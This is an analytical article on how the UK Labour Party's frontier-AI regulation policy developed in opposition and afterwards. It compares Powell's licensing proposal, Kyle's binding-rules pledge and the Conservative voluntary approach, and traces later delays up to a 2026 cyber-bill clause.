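# Labour's policy on frontier AI in opposition, 2023–2024

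## The Sunak government's approach to AI and its case for waiting to legislate

Between early 2023 and the general election of July 2024, the British Labour Party, then in opposition to Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, developed a policy on frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which only a few companies build. Both parties thought these models could be dangerous and wanted someone other than the developers to test them. Sunak's ministers relied on voluntary commitments, which are promises companies make to a government that no law enforces, but Labour came to want binding regulation, which places legal duties on companies whether or not they agree to them.

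An opposition in the British system can't put such a policy into effect, so it can mostly only promise what it would do after winning an election. The largest party outside government forms the official opposition, and its leader, Keir Starmer in these years, appoints a shadow cabinet. Each shadow secretary responds to a particular cabinet minister in the House of Commons and speaks for the party on that minister's subject, but has no department or civil servants. The opposition can propose changes to a bill, but a government with a majority can vote them down, and the government also decides which bills get most of Parliament's time.

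Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023 and put Michelle Donelan in charge of it. Labour had no matching shadow post until September. Until then Lucy Powell, who shadowed digital, culture, media and sport, spoke for the party on AI. She proposed licensing AI developers, which would mean requiring them to get a public body's permission first. In the September reshuffle Starmer gave the new DSIT post to Peter Kyle, who later promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Alex Davies-Jones was a junior spokesperson under Powell, as was Matt Rodda under Kyle. Andy Burnham's government abolished DSIT and shared out its functions in July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Powell became education secretary the same month, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named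 education secretary as science department axed* (2026).

### The March 2023 white paper

Donelan presented the UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on 29 March 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT. A white paper sets out government policy, often ahead of a bill. Its five principles applied to AI in every industry. AI systems should be safe, secure and hard to break. The organisations behind them should be suitably open about how the systems work and able to explain their results. The systems should treat people fairly, somebody should be answerable for them, and anyone harmed by a decision should be able to challenge it and have it put right.

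Ministers proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medical devices and data protection, work out what the principles meant in their own fields, rather than creating a new AI regulator. They reasoned that risk depends on how AI is used. Donelan's foreword gives the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice.

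The government did not initially put the principles into law because ministers thought that "new rigid and onerous legislative requirements" would hold back innovation and make the government slower to react. They expected to legislate later, "when parliamentary time allows", to give regulators a duty to have due regard to the principles, but reserved the right not to if the scheme worked without legislation. This duty would have placed no new obligations on the companies building the models.

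Relying on existing regulators is reasonable for most AI products, but it suits frontier models badly. A single model can write code, screen job applicants and answer medical questions, and no one regulator covers all of these uses. The UK government admitted in the white paper that some risks arise "in the gaps between" regulators' remits. Over the following months, ministers increasingly focused on these gaps and addressed them with agreements and a testing body instead of a law.

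### The Bletchley Park summit and the AI Safety Institute

On 26 October 2023, Sunak set out his plans for AI at the Royal Society. The government published its analysis of the risks the same day, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, that criminals could use it for cyber-attacks and fraud, and that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could completely lose control of it. He said that only the developers were testing for these risks, and that they were "marking their own homework" while competing to build the best models fastest. His remedy was an AI Safety Institute inside government.

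A week later, on 1 and 2 November, he hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. Its best-known product is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed. According to Donelan's written statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), the signatories agreed on an initial account of frontier AI and its risks and promised to keep working on a shared body of evidence. The declaration put no duty on any company. Many people had told Sunak not to invite China, and getting its signature was a diplomatic success.

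A smaller group made an agreement on pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model for dangerous abilities before its public release. This agreement mattered more for the argument with Labour. The parties, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), were the European Union and ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom), along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China was not among them. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the deal a landmark agreement among "like-minded governments" and companies, and said the British testers would be ready for the models due in 2024.

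Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records Donelan speaking in the Commons on 9 November of "Government-led testing pre-deployment", which she called "truly a game changer". Her written statement of the same day was more cautious, saying that the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models and that governments would develop their own testing "depending on their circumstances". Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the deal as non-binding. A non-binding agreement gives a government no power to demand a model from an unwilling developer or to delay its release.

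Seven companies also published their safety policies before the summit, after Donelan wrote to them asking for this. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, agreed to lead an international report on the state of the science, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next meetings.

The AI Safety Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, into which the government had already put £100 million. Ian Hogarth, the unpaid head of the taskforce, stayed on to lead it. Its job was to evaluate advanced models, do research on safety, and pass information between governments, companies and academics. It was explicitly not a regulator. If its staff found a dangerous capability, they would raise it with the developer and other parts of government. They would not certify models as safe, because officials doubted that existing techniques could justify doing so. The government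 renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and moved it to the Cabinet Office in the 2026 reorganisation.

### The case for not rushing

Sunak said at the Royal Society that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate". He called this a point of principle, since his government had a presumption in favour of innovation. He and Donelan also made a practical argument, which people could accept without being especially fond of technology companies.

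The government's case for waiting started from how limited the understanding of AI still was. Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". Developers themselves often didn't know what a model could do until they had tested it. Donelan gave a concrete example to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in February 2024 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Computing power was essential to building strong models at the time, she said, but better algorithms might come to matter more, and developers might learn to spread training across several sites instead of one large one. If Parliament had passed an Act that covered models based on the computing power used to build them, either development could have let dangerous models fall below the threshold, and ministers would have had to go back to Parliament to change it. Donelan did not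 want to "bind our hands" with a law that was already out of date when it took effect.

The government also argued that legislation would be too slow. Donelan told the Commons that a law takes about a year to pass in Britain, while the next set of models would come out within six months. A bill introduced in November 2023 would have come too late for the models released the following spring, but it might have been ready for the ones after those. The timetable also did not prevent ministers from pursuing voluntary measures while Parliament considered a bill. New models keep arriving faster than Parliament can pass laws, so a government that waits for this reason will have the same reason to wait the next year.

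A stronger argument is that the voluntary route produced something quickly. Giving evidence to MPs in December 2023, Donelan contrasted her institute with the EU's planned AI Office, which officials in Brussels had told her would take two to three years to become fully functional (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The British testers had already evaluated some existing models and shown their results at the summit. Any law on dangerous capabilities would need people who could recognise one, and Donelan repeated a saying in the field that those who truly understood it would fit into a single train carriage. Hiring them first made sense under either party's policy. Testing would also reduce the ignorance that made legislation risky, so the government could present its plan as examining the models, learning what was wrong with them and then writing the law.

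The government's last argument for waiting was that "AI does not respect borders," as Sunak put it. Donelan pointed out to the MPs that the vast majority of the companies were American. A British statute would have limited effect on a model that a firm in California trained and released, whereas an agreement with Washington and the firms might influence it. Some other governments, however, were not waiting. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI in the week of the summit, and the EU was finishing its AI Act. Donelan regarded the American order as complementary to her own approach and the European Act as a warning, since some member states feared it would stifle innovation.

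One of Donelan's most persistent questioners was a fellow Conservative, Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons committee. He noticed that the King's Speech of November 2023, which listed the government's bills for the coming session, left out even the modest duty on regulators that the white paper had led people to expect. He worried that other countries would set the rules instead. In December he asked Donelan how a one-clause bill telling regulators to have regard to the government's own principles could stifle innovation. She answered that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect alone, and that any AI bill would surely have to tackle other issues too. This was a weak answer, because ministers had written the principles themselves and a duty to consider them was unlikely to go out of date in six months. It did show that she was thinking of a broader law and had no date for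 it.

### The February 2024 response and the conditions for a law

Ministers accepted that voluntary commitments would not be enough permanently. "Absolutely, we will eventually have to legislate," Donelan told Clark in the Commons, and in December she said that every nation would. The government's fullest statement was its reply to the white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which she published on 6 February 2024. In it, ministers argued for eventually placing targeted binding requirements on the small number of organisations developing what they called highly capable general-purpose AI, a term they defined the same way as frontier AI.

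They said they had singled out these developers because regulators had the least power over them, although their systems carried some of the greatest potential risk. In a hypothetical case, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's foundation model (a large model that others adapt for their own products). The model learned from biased employment records, so the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, who brings a discrimination claim. The law commonly holds the last business in the supply chain liable. Here that is the accountancy firm, which could not have found or fixed the fault, while the company that trained the model is the hardest to hold responsible.

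The new rules would place special duties on developers whose models exceeded a set level of capability. Ministers suggested setting this threshold by combining the computing power used in training with the model's results on tests in risky areas, and they wanted it to be able to change as the technology developed. This would partly address Donelan's own concern that a law could become outdated. The duties might cover openness about training data, risk management, corporate governance, and steps against misuse or unfair bias. Ministers left open what new powers regulators would need, how enforcement would work, and at what stage it might be necessary to pause a model's development.

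The government also acknowledged weaknesses in the voluntary system. Companies were competing intensely to release more capable models, and the government accepted that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. It also said that voluntary arrangements would become "much harder" to govern if many more firms reached the frontier.

Even so, the conditions for acting were demanding. The government would consider binding measures if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and it had identified targeted ones that would work better. It would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively, conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk, and be confident that a law would reduce risk significantly "without unduly dampening innovation and competition". Although each condition was sensible, meeting them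 all would require a good deal of certainty about a technology that, on the government's own account, nobody yet fully understood. Much of the evidence on whether the voluntary system was failing would also have to come from testing that the companies had agreed to and could withdraw from. Ministers set no date for the decision. Donelan had already ruled out a bill in that session of Parliament, which turned out to be the last before the election.

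## Lucy Powell's proposal to license AI developers

Eight months before ministers published those conditions, Labour had floated a much stricter rule. On 5 June 2023 Lucy Powell told the Guardian that companies should need a licence "in order to build these models", according to Fox News' *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'*. She named medicines and nuclear power as the industries to copy. Isabel Hardman wrote in the Spectator's *Labour’s AI attack strategy comes unstuck* that the scheme could be run by an arm's-length body, a public body that works at some distance from ministers.

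Powell's main complaint was that nobody regulated how companies built large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The white paper left this gap open by relying on existing regulators, who could act against a faulty product without touching the model underneath it. Later in June, Powell told the trade publication Tech Monitor that there was "no accountability or auditing" of how developers built these models or whose data they used. She thought a regulator could catch copyright violations and discrimination by examining models before release. People still make this argument, including Ritchie, who warned the government in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026) that public services built on a few American and Chinese models would be only as sound as those models.

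She also told the Guardian that AI was moving so fast that it needed "an active, interventionist government approach, rather than a laissez-faire one". She was mostly worried about bias, discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs, and expected economic disruption on the scale of the deindustrialisation of the 1970s and 1980s. On the same day, Matt Clifford, an adviser to Sunak, warned in an interview that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans". Although the government talked about mass death, it preferred voluntary commitments to licences.

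### How a licence would work

Licensing prohibits an activity unless a regulator permits it, whereas most regulation lets companies act without prior permission as long as they follow the rules. An AI developer would have to apply to the regulator with evidence that its model, or its plan for building one, was safe enough. Officials would examine the evidence, ask for more if needed, and then refuse permission or grant it with conditions, such as reporting accidents and admitting inspectors. The regulator could suspend or revoke the licence if the developer broke the conditions or a new danger came to light.

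Licensing would put the burden of proof on developers, who could not go ahead until they had satisfied the regulator. Donelan and Sunak treated ignorance about AI as a reason to hold off legislating, but under a licensing law it would be a reason to withhold a licence. The regulator could also stop a dangerous model, which the AI Safety Institute had no power to do.

Powell was less clear about when a developer would need the licence. She talked to the Guardian about permission to build a model, but to Tech Monitor about scrutiny before release. Before training begins there is no model to test, so a regulator can judge only the company, its security and its plans. Before release it can test the model itself, but by then the developer has the model and may already be using it. Powell's two comparisons differ in the same way, because a drug company needs its main licence to sell a drug and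 a nuclear operator needs one to build a plant.

#### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug in Britain applies to the medicines regulator with the results of laboratory work and clinical trials. The application covers a particular illness and dose, and the regulator weighs the benefit to patients with that illness against the harm. Some of this applies fairly well to AI. As with drugs, the maker knows far more about the product than the buyer does, and a fault can reach millions of people before anyone notices. The medicines rule also covers drugs made abroad, which matters because most frontier AI developers are American.

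Medicines are licensed to treat particular conditions, but a general-purpose model has no particular use. The same system drafts contracts and gives medical advice, and its users find new purposes for it after release. Medicines regulators accept that doctors sometimes prescribe drugs for conditions outside the licence, but for language models such unplanned uses are normal. A drug also keeps the same formula after approval, whereas developers update their models and customers connect them to other software. AI also had no accepted test equivalent to the clinical trial, and government officials declined to certify models as safe for much the same reason.

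#### Nuclear power

Nobody may build or run a nuclear power station in Britain without a site licence. The nuclear regulator assesses the operator as well as the design, and continues inspections until the plant has closed and the site is clear. This kind of licensing fits frontier AI better in one respect, because a regulator can judge whether an organisation is competent and careful even when it can't predict everything the AI system will do. Both industries also have few operators, all running expensive projects, and an accident in either could hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

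Unlike a reactor, a trained model is a set of files that can be copied, so withdrawing a developer's licence won't bring back copies it has already published for anyone to download. Engineers also understand how reactors fail much better than anyone understood how language models failed in 2023. The bigger problem for a British law is that a company without a British licence to build a model could train it in California and serve British customers over the internet. Powell's rule would then have bound London-based Google DeepMind, at least for work done in Britain, and missed most of its rivals. If models had instead needed a licence for release in Britain, as medicines do, the rule would have covered all these companies, but some might have kept their best models out of the country.

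### Starmer at London Tech Week

Keir Starmer said at London Tech Week on 13 June, eight days after Powell's interview, that Britain would need "an overarching regulatory framework of some sort", Tech Monitor reported. He thought Labour's version would be broader than the government's principles, and he said that "foundation AI needs regulation", which would take international leadership as well as action at home. This supported Powell's main point, that the models themselves needed rules, but did not commit him to licensing. Tech Monitor suggested that a licensing regime might follow, but none of the remarks it quoted from Starmer mentions one.

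Starmer was more concerned about jobs than catastrophe. He said finance and the creative industries "could be fairly wiped out", according to Computer Weekly's *London Tech Week*, and complained that Britain had only "piecemeal sector-by-sector regulation". He expected the effects within 12 to 18 months, rather than the five to seven years others assumed. City AM's *What we learned from Keir Starmer on AI* described him as "light on threats of existential wipeout". LBC's *Put ‘public good’ at heart of AI and new tech* (2023), an advance report of the speech, said he would warn that AI could deepen inequality and leave some communities poorer.

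These remarks date from June 2023, although some later summaries place them in June 2024, during the election campaign. City AM reports that Starmer told the same audience he had heard, over the previous few days, of Boris Johnson's resignation and Nicola Sturgeon's arrest, both of which happened in June 2023.

### Workers, surveillance and fairness

Labour's other speeches that summer were wider in scope and vaguer about the remedy. On 29 June Alex Davies-Jones, Powell's junior spokesperson, closed a Commons debate on AI for the opposition. She acknowledged risks "from the immediate to the existential", mocked the government's "test and learn" approach as "hurt first, fix later", and asked the minister what assessment he had made of regulating foundation models now. But Davies-Jones (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not mention a licence, although Powell had proposed one less than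 four weeks earlier. She spent much of the speech on skills, broadband and public bodies' use of AI.

Powell gave her own speech to AI industry leaders in July. Tech Monitor, which saw the text beforehand, reported that she would call the government's approach "confused, chaotic and slow" and ask who would benefit from the technology. BT had recently announced that it might cut as many as 55,000 jobs over the decade, partly through AI. Powell worried that workers would end up "on the wrong side of biased algorithms and robot firing". Labour would make sure that companies designed their systems for surveillance, performance management, hiring and dismissal with workers' safety in mind. It would also set up a body called Skills England to improve training.

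Little of this concerns frontier AI. A firm can monitor its warehouse staff or reject job applicants with fairly simple software, and licensing the few companies at the frontier would not stop it. Protecting workers would require employment and data protection law. Labour's broad complaint in the summer of 2023 was that technology was being imposed on people without their consent, and Powell's licence was one possible remedy for part of that problem.

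### Objections to the licence

In the week of the Guardian interview, Sarah Montague asked Powell on the BBC radio programme *The World at One* how the licensing system would work. "I don't have all the answers to that regulatory framework," Powell replied. She said she would quickly bring together a group of people to work on it with the government, and again pointed to nuclear power and medicines. Hardman thought this typical of a party that kept saying it would do better without explaining how. Hetan Shah, the chief executive of the British Academy, told Tech Monitor that both parties' ideas were "probably more signals of intent" than worked-out proposals.

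Powell's proposal left out most of the policy by not saying what evidence a developer would need to get a licence. Some vagueness was forgivable, since an opposition spokesperson has no civil servants to design a regulator. Without an agreed test, though, a licensing body might block every model or give official approval to whatever companies submitted. Powell's expert group might have devised a test, but she was asking people to accept the prohibition first.

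Montague also asked why Labour had said so little about AI before if it was so worried, and whether Sunak, who was in Washington for talks on the subject, was already doing what Powell wanted. Powell answered that the prime minister had also come to it late, since his AI strategy was only two months old. She could have defended herself better by citing her own record. A month before ChatGPT came out, she had complained in *Labour’s ambition for a new settlement for the digital age* (Powell, 2022) of lives "shaped by opaque algorithms", and she had also opposed the government's data protection bill in the Commons for tipping the balance "away from individuals and workers towards companies". The charge of lateness was fair on large language models specifically, though it concerned Labour's credibility rather than the merits of licensing.

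A more practical worry was the effect on small companies. An application that a large company could hand to its lawyers might put a start-up out of business. An industry source told the New Statesman that autumn that any licence would need a "tiered approach" to avoid disadvantaging smaller businesses (Dawood, *Will Labour grasp the opportunities of new technology?*). The full process might apply only above a capability threshold, with lighter duties or none below it. That would answer most of the objection, since very few start-ups train frontier models. It would also reduce the suspicion that licensing suits the incumbents. Tech Monitor's reporting gave some reason for that suspicion, since licensing already featured heavily in the big technology companies' own discussions of AI.

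Tiers would not have resolved how to license open models, whose developers let anyone download and alter them. Requiring a licence for every altered version would have given the regulator more applications than it could handle, while requiring none would have let users remove the safeguards on which the original approval was based. Labour was courting these developers by February 2024, when Chi Onwurah, a shadow science minister, promised that a Labour government would support the open source community, according to ITPro's *Labour teases AI strategy plans ahead of 2024 general election* (2024).

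Some in the industry also disliked the idea of a central AI regulator. In October 2023 a witness speaking for technology companies told a parliamentary committee that rules should come from each sector's regulator, which knew the existing law and how firms in its field used AI. But the witness conceded that Britain's more than 95 regulators had "varying degrees of expertise and capacity". This supports Powell's proposal a little, because if many regulators can't assess a large model, there is a case for one body that can, and it could work alongside the others.

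### What became of the proposal

The licence never became settled party policy. In June 2023 Starmer's office was reviewing a policy paper by Powell, apparently the green paper (a discussion document) on digital policy that Labour had promised for May and that Powell then promised for the end of the summer. Tech Monitor reported that party insiders were meanwhile accusing her of "freelancing" on AI, because it was unclear who in the shadow cabinet spoke for what. The green paper does not seem to have come out. In September the technology brief went to Peter Kyle.

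Labour produced a formal text that year through its National Policy Forum, in which representatives of members, unions and politicians negotiate a programme. The resulting *National Policy Forum Final Policy Documents* contain a short passage on AI, which repeats almost word for word a formula from Powell's July speech about fairness, accountability and "safety by design". It promises only to "explore whether" companies building foundation models should "also be subject to regulation". That is weaker than what Starmer had said on stage in June, and far short of a licence. The timing may be part of the reason, since party officials had circulated the draft in May, before Powell's interview. But the forum met to settle amendments in July, so it could have added the licence then.

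The 116-page programme went to a vote at the party's conference in Liverpool that October, according to LabourList (2023). LabourList reported that delegates also passed a motion on AI in the workplace, which was closer to the party's main interest.

No one announced that the licensing proposal had been dropped. Dawood found in November that frontbenchers had discussed it, and that the party still hadn't decided whether to create a new regulator or give more powers to an existing one. By then Kyle had promised narrower duties to report and test powerful models, with no general requirement for permission. In March 2024 he was promising an AI strategy on the "deployment and the uptake" of the technology, and UKTN's *Labour to publish AI strategy and revamp tech regulation, says Peter Kyle* (2024) reported that it was expected within weeks. ITPro later reported that it was a couple of weeks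 away, but it does not seem to have been published before the election. The manifesto pledge on powerful models, which City AM's *Sunak missed the mark on AI* quoted that July, promised "binding regulation" and did not mention licences.

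## Peter Kyle's pledge of binding rules for frontier developers

On 2 November 2023, after two months in the technology brief, Kyle announced a Labour plan that was milder than Powell's licence but firmer than anything Sunak had asked of the companies. Sunak announced the Bletchley testing agreement the same day. Labour gave three more versions of the pledge before the election, and the last was by far the shortest.

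### Four versions of the pledge

The first version of the pledge already contained most of the policy. Companies would have to report before training a model above a capability threshold. They would have to carry out safety tests with independent oversight, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023). Labour also wanted duties on information security, which for an AI developer largely means preventing theft of the trained model.

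In February 2024, on the BBC and during a visit to the United States, Kyle promised to replace the voluntary code with a statutory one. According to Deniston, Edwards and Bond's summary in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, companies would have a legal duty to share test results with the government. This was new, because under the November version an independent overseer might have seen a worrying result without ministers hearing of it.

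On 12 June 2024, three weeks before the election, Kyle added the AI Safety Institute to the pledge. He told London Tech Week that Labour would keep the institute and "put it on a statutory footing", so that an Act of Parliament would provide for its existence and define its powers. He also sought to reassure the audience, saying "We don't seek to disrupt the voluntary code," according to Davies in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*. The law would hold companies to standards they had already accepted, and would apply the same standards to new entrants. Kyle now spoke of making the labs "release their safety data", without making clear whether the public or only officials would see it.

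In its manifesto, published the next day, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but that sentence did not mention reporting, testing, shared data or the institute. The wording mattered because the House of Lords, by convention, does not block a bill that carries out a manifesto promise. A minister could have cited the sentence in support of almost any law on frontier developers, including a very weak one.

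Labour does not seem to have published a fuller paper on AI before the election. Kyle's promised strategy never appeared. The newsletter Transformer relied on the manifesto and Kyle's remarks when it summarised the party's commitments the morning after the vote. It also noted reports that Kirsty Innes of the think tank Labour Together was "effectively writing the party's AI policy", and that the company Faculty AI had lent Kyle's office a member of staff to work on it.

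### From training plan to release

Under Kyle's plan, a London company that wanted to train a model far more capable than its last one would first have to work out whether the new model was likely to pass the threshold. If so, it would have to tell the government before training began. It could then start without government approval.

The company would have to guard the model against theft, since a thief could run the finished files without the company's safeguards. After training, its staff would test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. Somebody independent would oversee the tests, but Labour didn't say whether that meant checking the company's methods or running separate tests. The company would then send the results to the government.

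Kyle's plan, as he described it, would have required companies to test their models and report the results, but he had not promised ministers a power to delay a release. If tests showed that a model was very good at breaking into hospital computers, the company could still have released it after reporting the results. Ministers could have contacted the chief executive, warned the hospitals or threatened a new law. A licensing law that covered release would have required the company to hold the model back until it had satisfied the regulator.

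Notification would still have given officials months of warning before a powerful model arrived, and made it illegal for a company to hide a training run or a bad result. It also avoided the worst difficulty with Powell's licence, the lack of an agreed test of safety, because officials can learn from test results without one. But the decision to release a model would have stayed with the company, which had the most to gain from releasing it.

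### Kyle's reasons

On the BBC, Kyle argued that lawmakers had acted too late on social media and should not do the same with AI. Parliament had not passed the Online Safety Act until October 2023, more than four years after the government published its first proposals, and by then the platforms were part of most people's lives. This was a decent answer to Donelan's point that legislation is slow, since that is also a reason to start early. The comparison is less helpful for deciding what the law should contain, because MPs could see many of the harms of social media when they legislated but would have to base rules for frontier AI partly on predictions. Duties to report and test suit that situation fairly well, since they produce information before anyone has to decide what to forbid.

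Kyle also thought that people would not accept the technology unless they trusted it. He talked of earlier cancer diagnosis and less traffic, but said that Britain would get these benefits only if it could "get on top of the risks and build public trust", LBC reported. He drew on Sunak in his argument about security, saying that if the prime minister believed AI posed national security risks that could end "our way of life", it was not good enough to say he would not rush. In office Kyle went further, warning that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", in remarks that PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* later quoted against the government.

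Labour's hopes for economic growth were a major reason it confined the new duties to a handful of firms while promising faster approvals for other companies. At London Tech Week, Kyle spent much of his time on getting businesses to adopt AI and letting technology companies build data centres with fewer planning delays. He asked why government was "the most significant barrier" when it could be a partner. The manifesto also promised a Regulatory Innovation Office to help existing regulators update their rules and approve new products faster, according to LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024).

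### What Labour left open

Labour never said where the capability threshold would lie, and setting one would have been difficult because Kyle wanted companies to report before training a model, when nobody can yet measure its capability. The law would have had to rely on the company's own forecast or on a proxy such as computing power, and Donelan had already explained how better algorithms could make a compute threshold obsolete.

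Kyle also did not name a regulator. The AI Safety Institute was the obvious candidate, but a statutory footing doesn't by itself make a testing body a regulator, and its staff might have worried that companies would be less frank with an organisation that could punish them. Kyle did not set out any penalties either. A small fine for late reporting would hardly deter a company expecting billions from a new model.

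The largest gap concerned foreign firms. Kyle did not explain how a British minister would learn of a training run in Texas, or what would happen if the company declined to report it. Parliament could have made the duties a condition of selling in Britain, as it does with medicines. That would have worked for testing before release, but it is harder to see how it would have worked for reporting before training, when the company might not have decided where to sell the model. Companies would have lobbied mostly over details like these, but an opposition can leave them to civil servants. Transformer noted a Politico report that officials had begun drafting legislation for Labour before the election.

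### The bill that did not arrive

Starmer's government said in its first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. This wording committed it only to seeking a law, and the speech named no AI bill, although press reports had led people to expect one. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reported that the government had pulled the bill at the last minute for undisclosed reasons. Deniston and colleagues suggested that ministers might not have had time to work out the detail. The briefing notes did not indicate what the requirements would be.

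Kyle, now technology secretary, spent the start of 2025 promoting the government's plan for AI and growth. He said that "blockers" had controlled public discourse for too long and held the sector back. A critic in Just Security complained that this was the language of the technology industry. Ministers repeatedly put off the bill that year. According to the Guardian, they first wanted to stay in step with the new Trump administration, and then decided on a broader bill, also covering copyright, that would take longer. The White House was pressing Britain not to hold back AI companies, most of them American. DSIT maintained, as its Conservative ministers had in 2023, that existing rules already regulated AI.

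Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* cited YouGov polling in which 90 per cent of people backed approval before companies trained frontier models, roughly Powell's licence, and nearly four in five wanted a UK AI regulator. Oddly, fewer people wanted a regulator than wanted the approvals it would presumably give, so the wording of YouGov's questions may have affected the exact figures. Even so, there was little sign that voters were holding ministers back.

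Some of the complaints came from people who wanted less regulation. In a Lords debate in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a speaker who praised the Conservatives' legacy on AI said that the government was leaving companies "in a state of flux" while they had to prepare for possibly heavy-handed measures. A company deciding where to build can plan more easily for a strict law, or for no law, than for one that ministers keep promising and postponing.

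By March the government had also changed its position on the institute. Hersey (2026) reported in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* that the AI minister said the institute did not need extra statutory powers, because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. This directly contradicted Kyle's promise of June 2024. The reasoning was also doubtful, since the government had failed for 20 months to produce a bill it said it wanted. In June the Labour peer Baroness Alexander told the Lords that regulation across sectors would come and only its timing was in question. She thought the government was afraid of impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

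The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that a proposed law on testing models before release had lapsed in Starmer's last months as prime minister. It would have come closest to Kyle's original plan. In August, Ritchie had argued for a similar law to enforce the promises on testing and transparency that most frontier companies had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ministers preferred to regulate AI "at the point of use", as Baroness Lloyd put it, through regulators who knew their own sectors. Ritchie accepted that this worked for some problems, but complained that Britain had stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models.

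### The case against a bill for its own sake

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and later gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, an AI lawyer at the firm CMS, said in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover models that companies train abroad and offer to British users, which was the problem Labour had set out to solve.

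He made a better case at Imperial College on 12 October. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until the state created an inspectorate in 1833 to enforce them. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but would not "look to law alone", and said that no single country could deal with models that spread freely across borders. A law on frontier AI would be useless without people able to examine the models. But the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, and the AI Security Institute has no comparable right of access to models. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament on the same day, describes several weeks of talks with the labs and the American government to keep the institute's access to unreleased models.

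### The October clause

In that statement Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI-driven attacks and loss of control. The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as energy, health and water, and had reached the Lords in June (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed adding a clause to the bill that would give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in an emergency (Sobel, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). In September, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers had also called for a "kill switch". Ministers were then exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks, according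 to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said it was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted the clause much more broadly, saying that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and impose sanctions on those that refused. A developer might come within the law as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model.

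If Smith is right, the clause would give ministers some of what Kyle promised and resolve the question of foreign firms, which he left open. But the duties Kyle proposed would have begun when a company planned to train a powerful model, while the clause's duties would depend on who was using the model once it existed. How far the powers reach will depend heavily on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make later under an Act. The government has promised to consult industry on these rules, which Parliament can reject but can hardly ever amend.

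Smith objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving perhaps one day for real scrutiny. The complaint is fair for a power of this size, especially after Labour had gone more than two years without publishing a bill that MPs could examine properly. Smith also feared that companies would keep new models out of Britain, and cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI in which developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law that could have caused the UK delays, but the higher EU figure gives the worry some support.

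The cyber bill did not satisfy the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the mostly Labour group of MPs who scrutinise the business department. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The ten gaps it listed included the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, safety evidence before release and statutory powers to access models. Kyle had promised something on each of these, but he had not promised the power to restrict or halt deployment that the MPs also wanted.

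### International principles first

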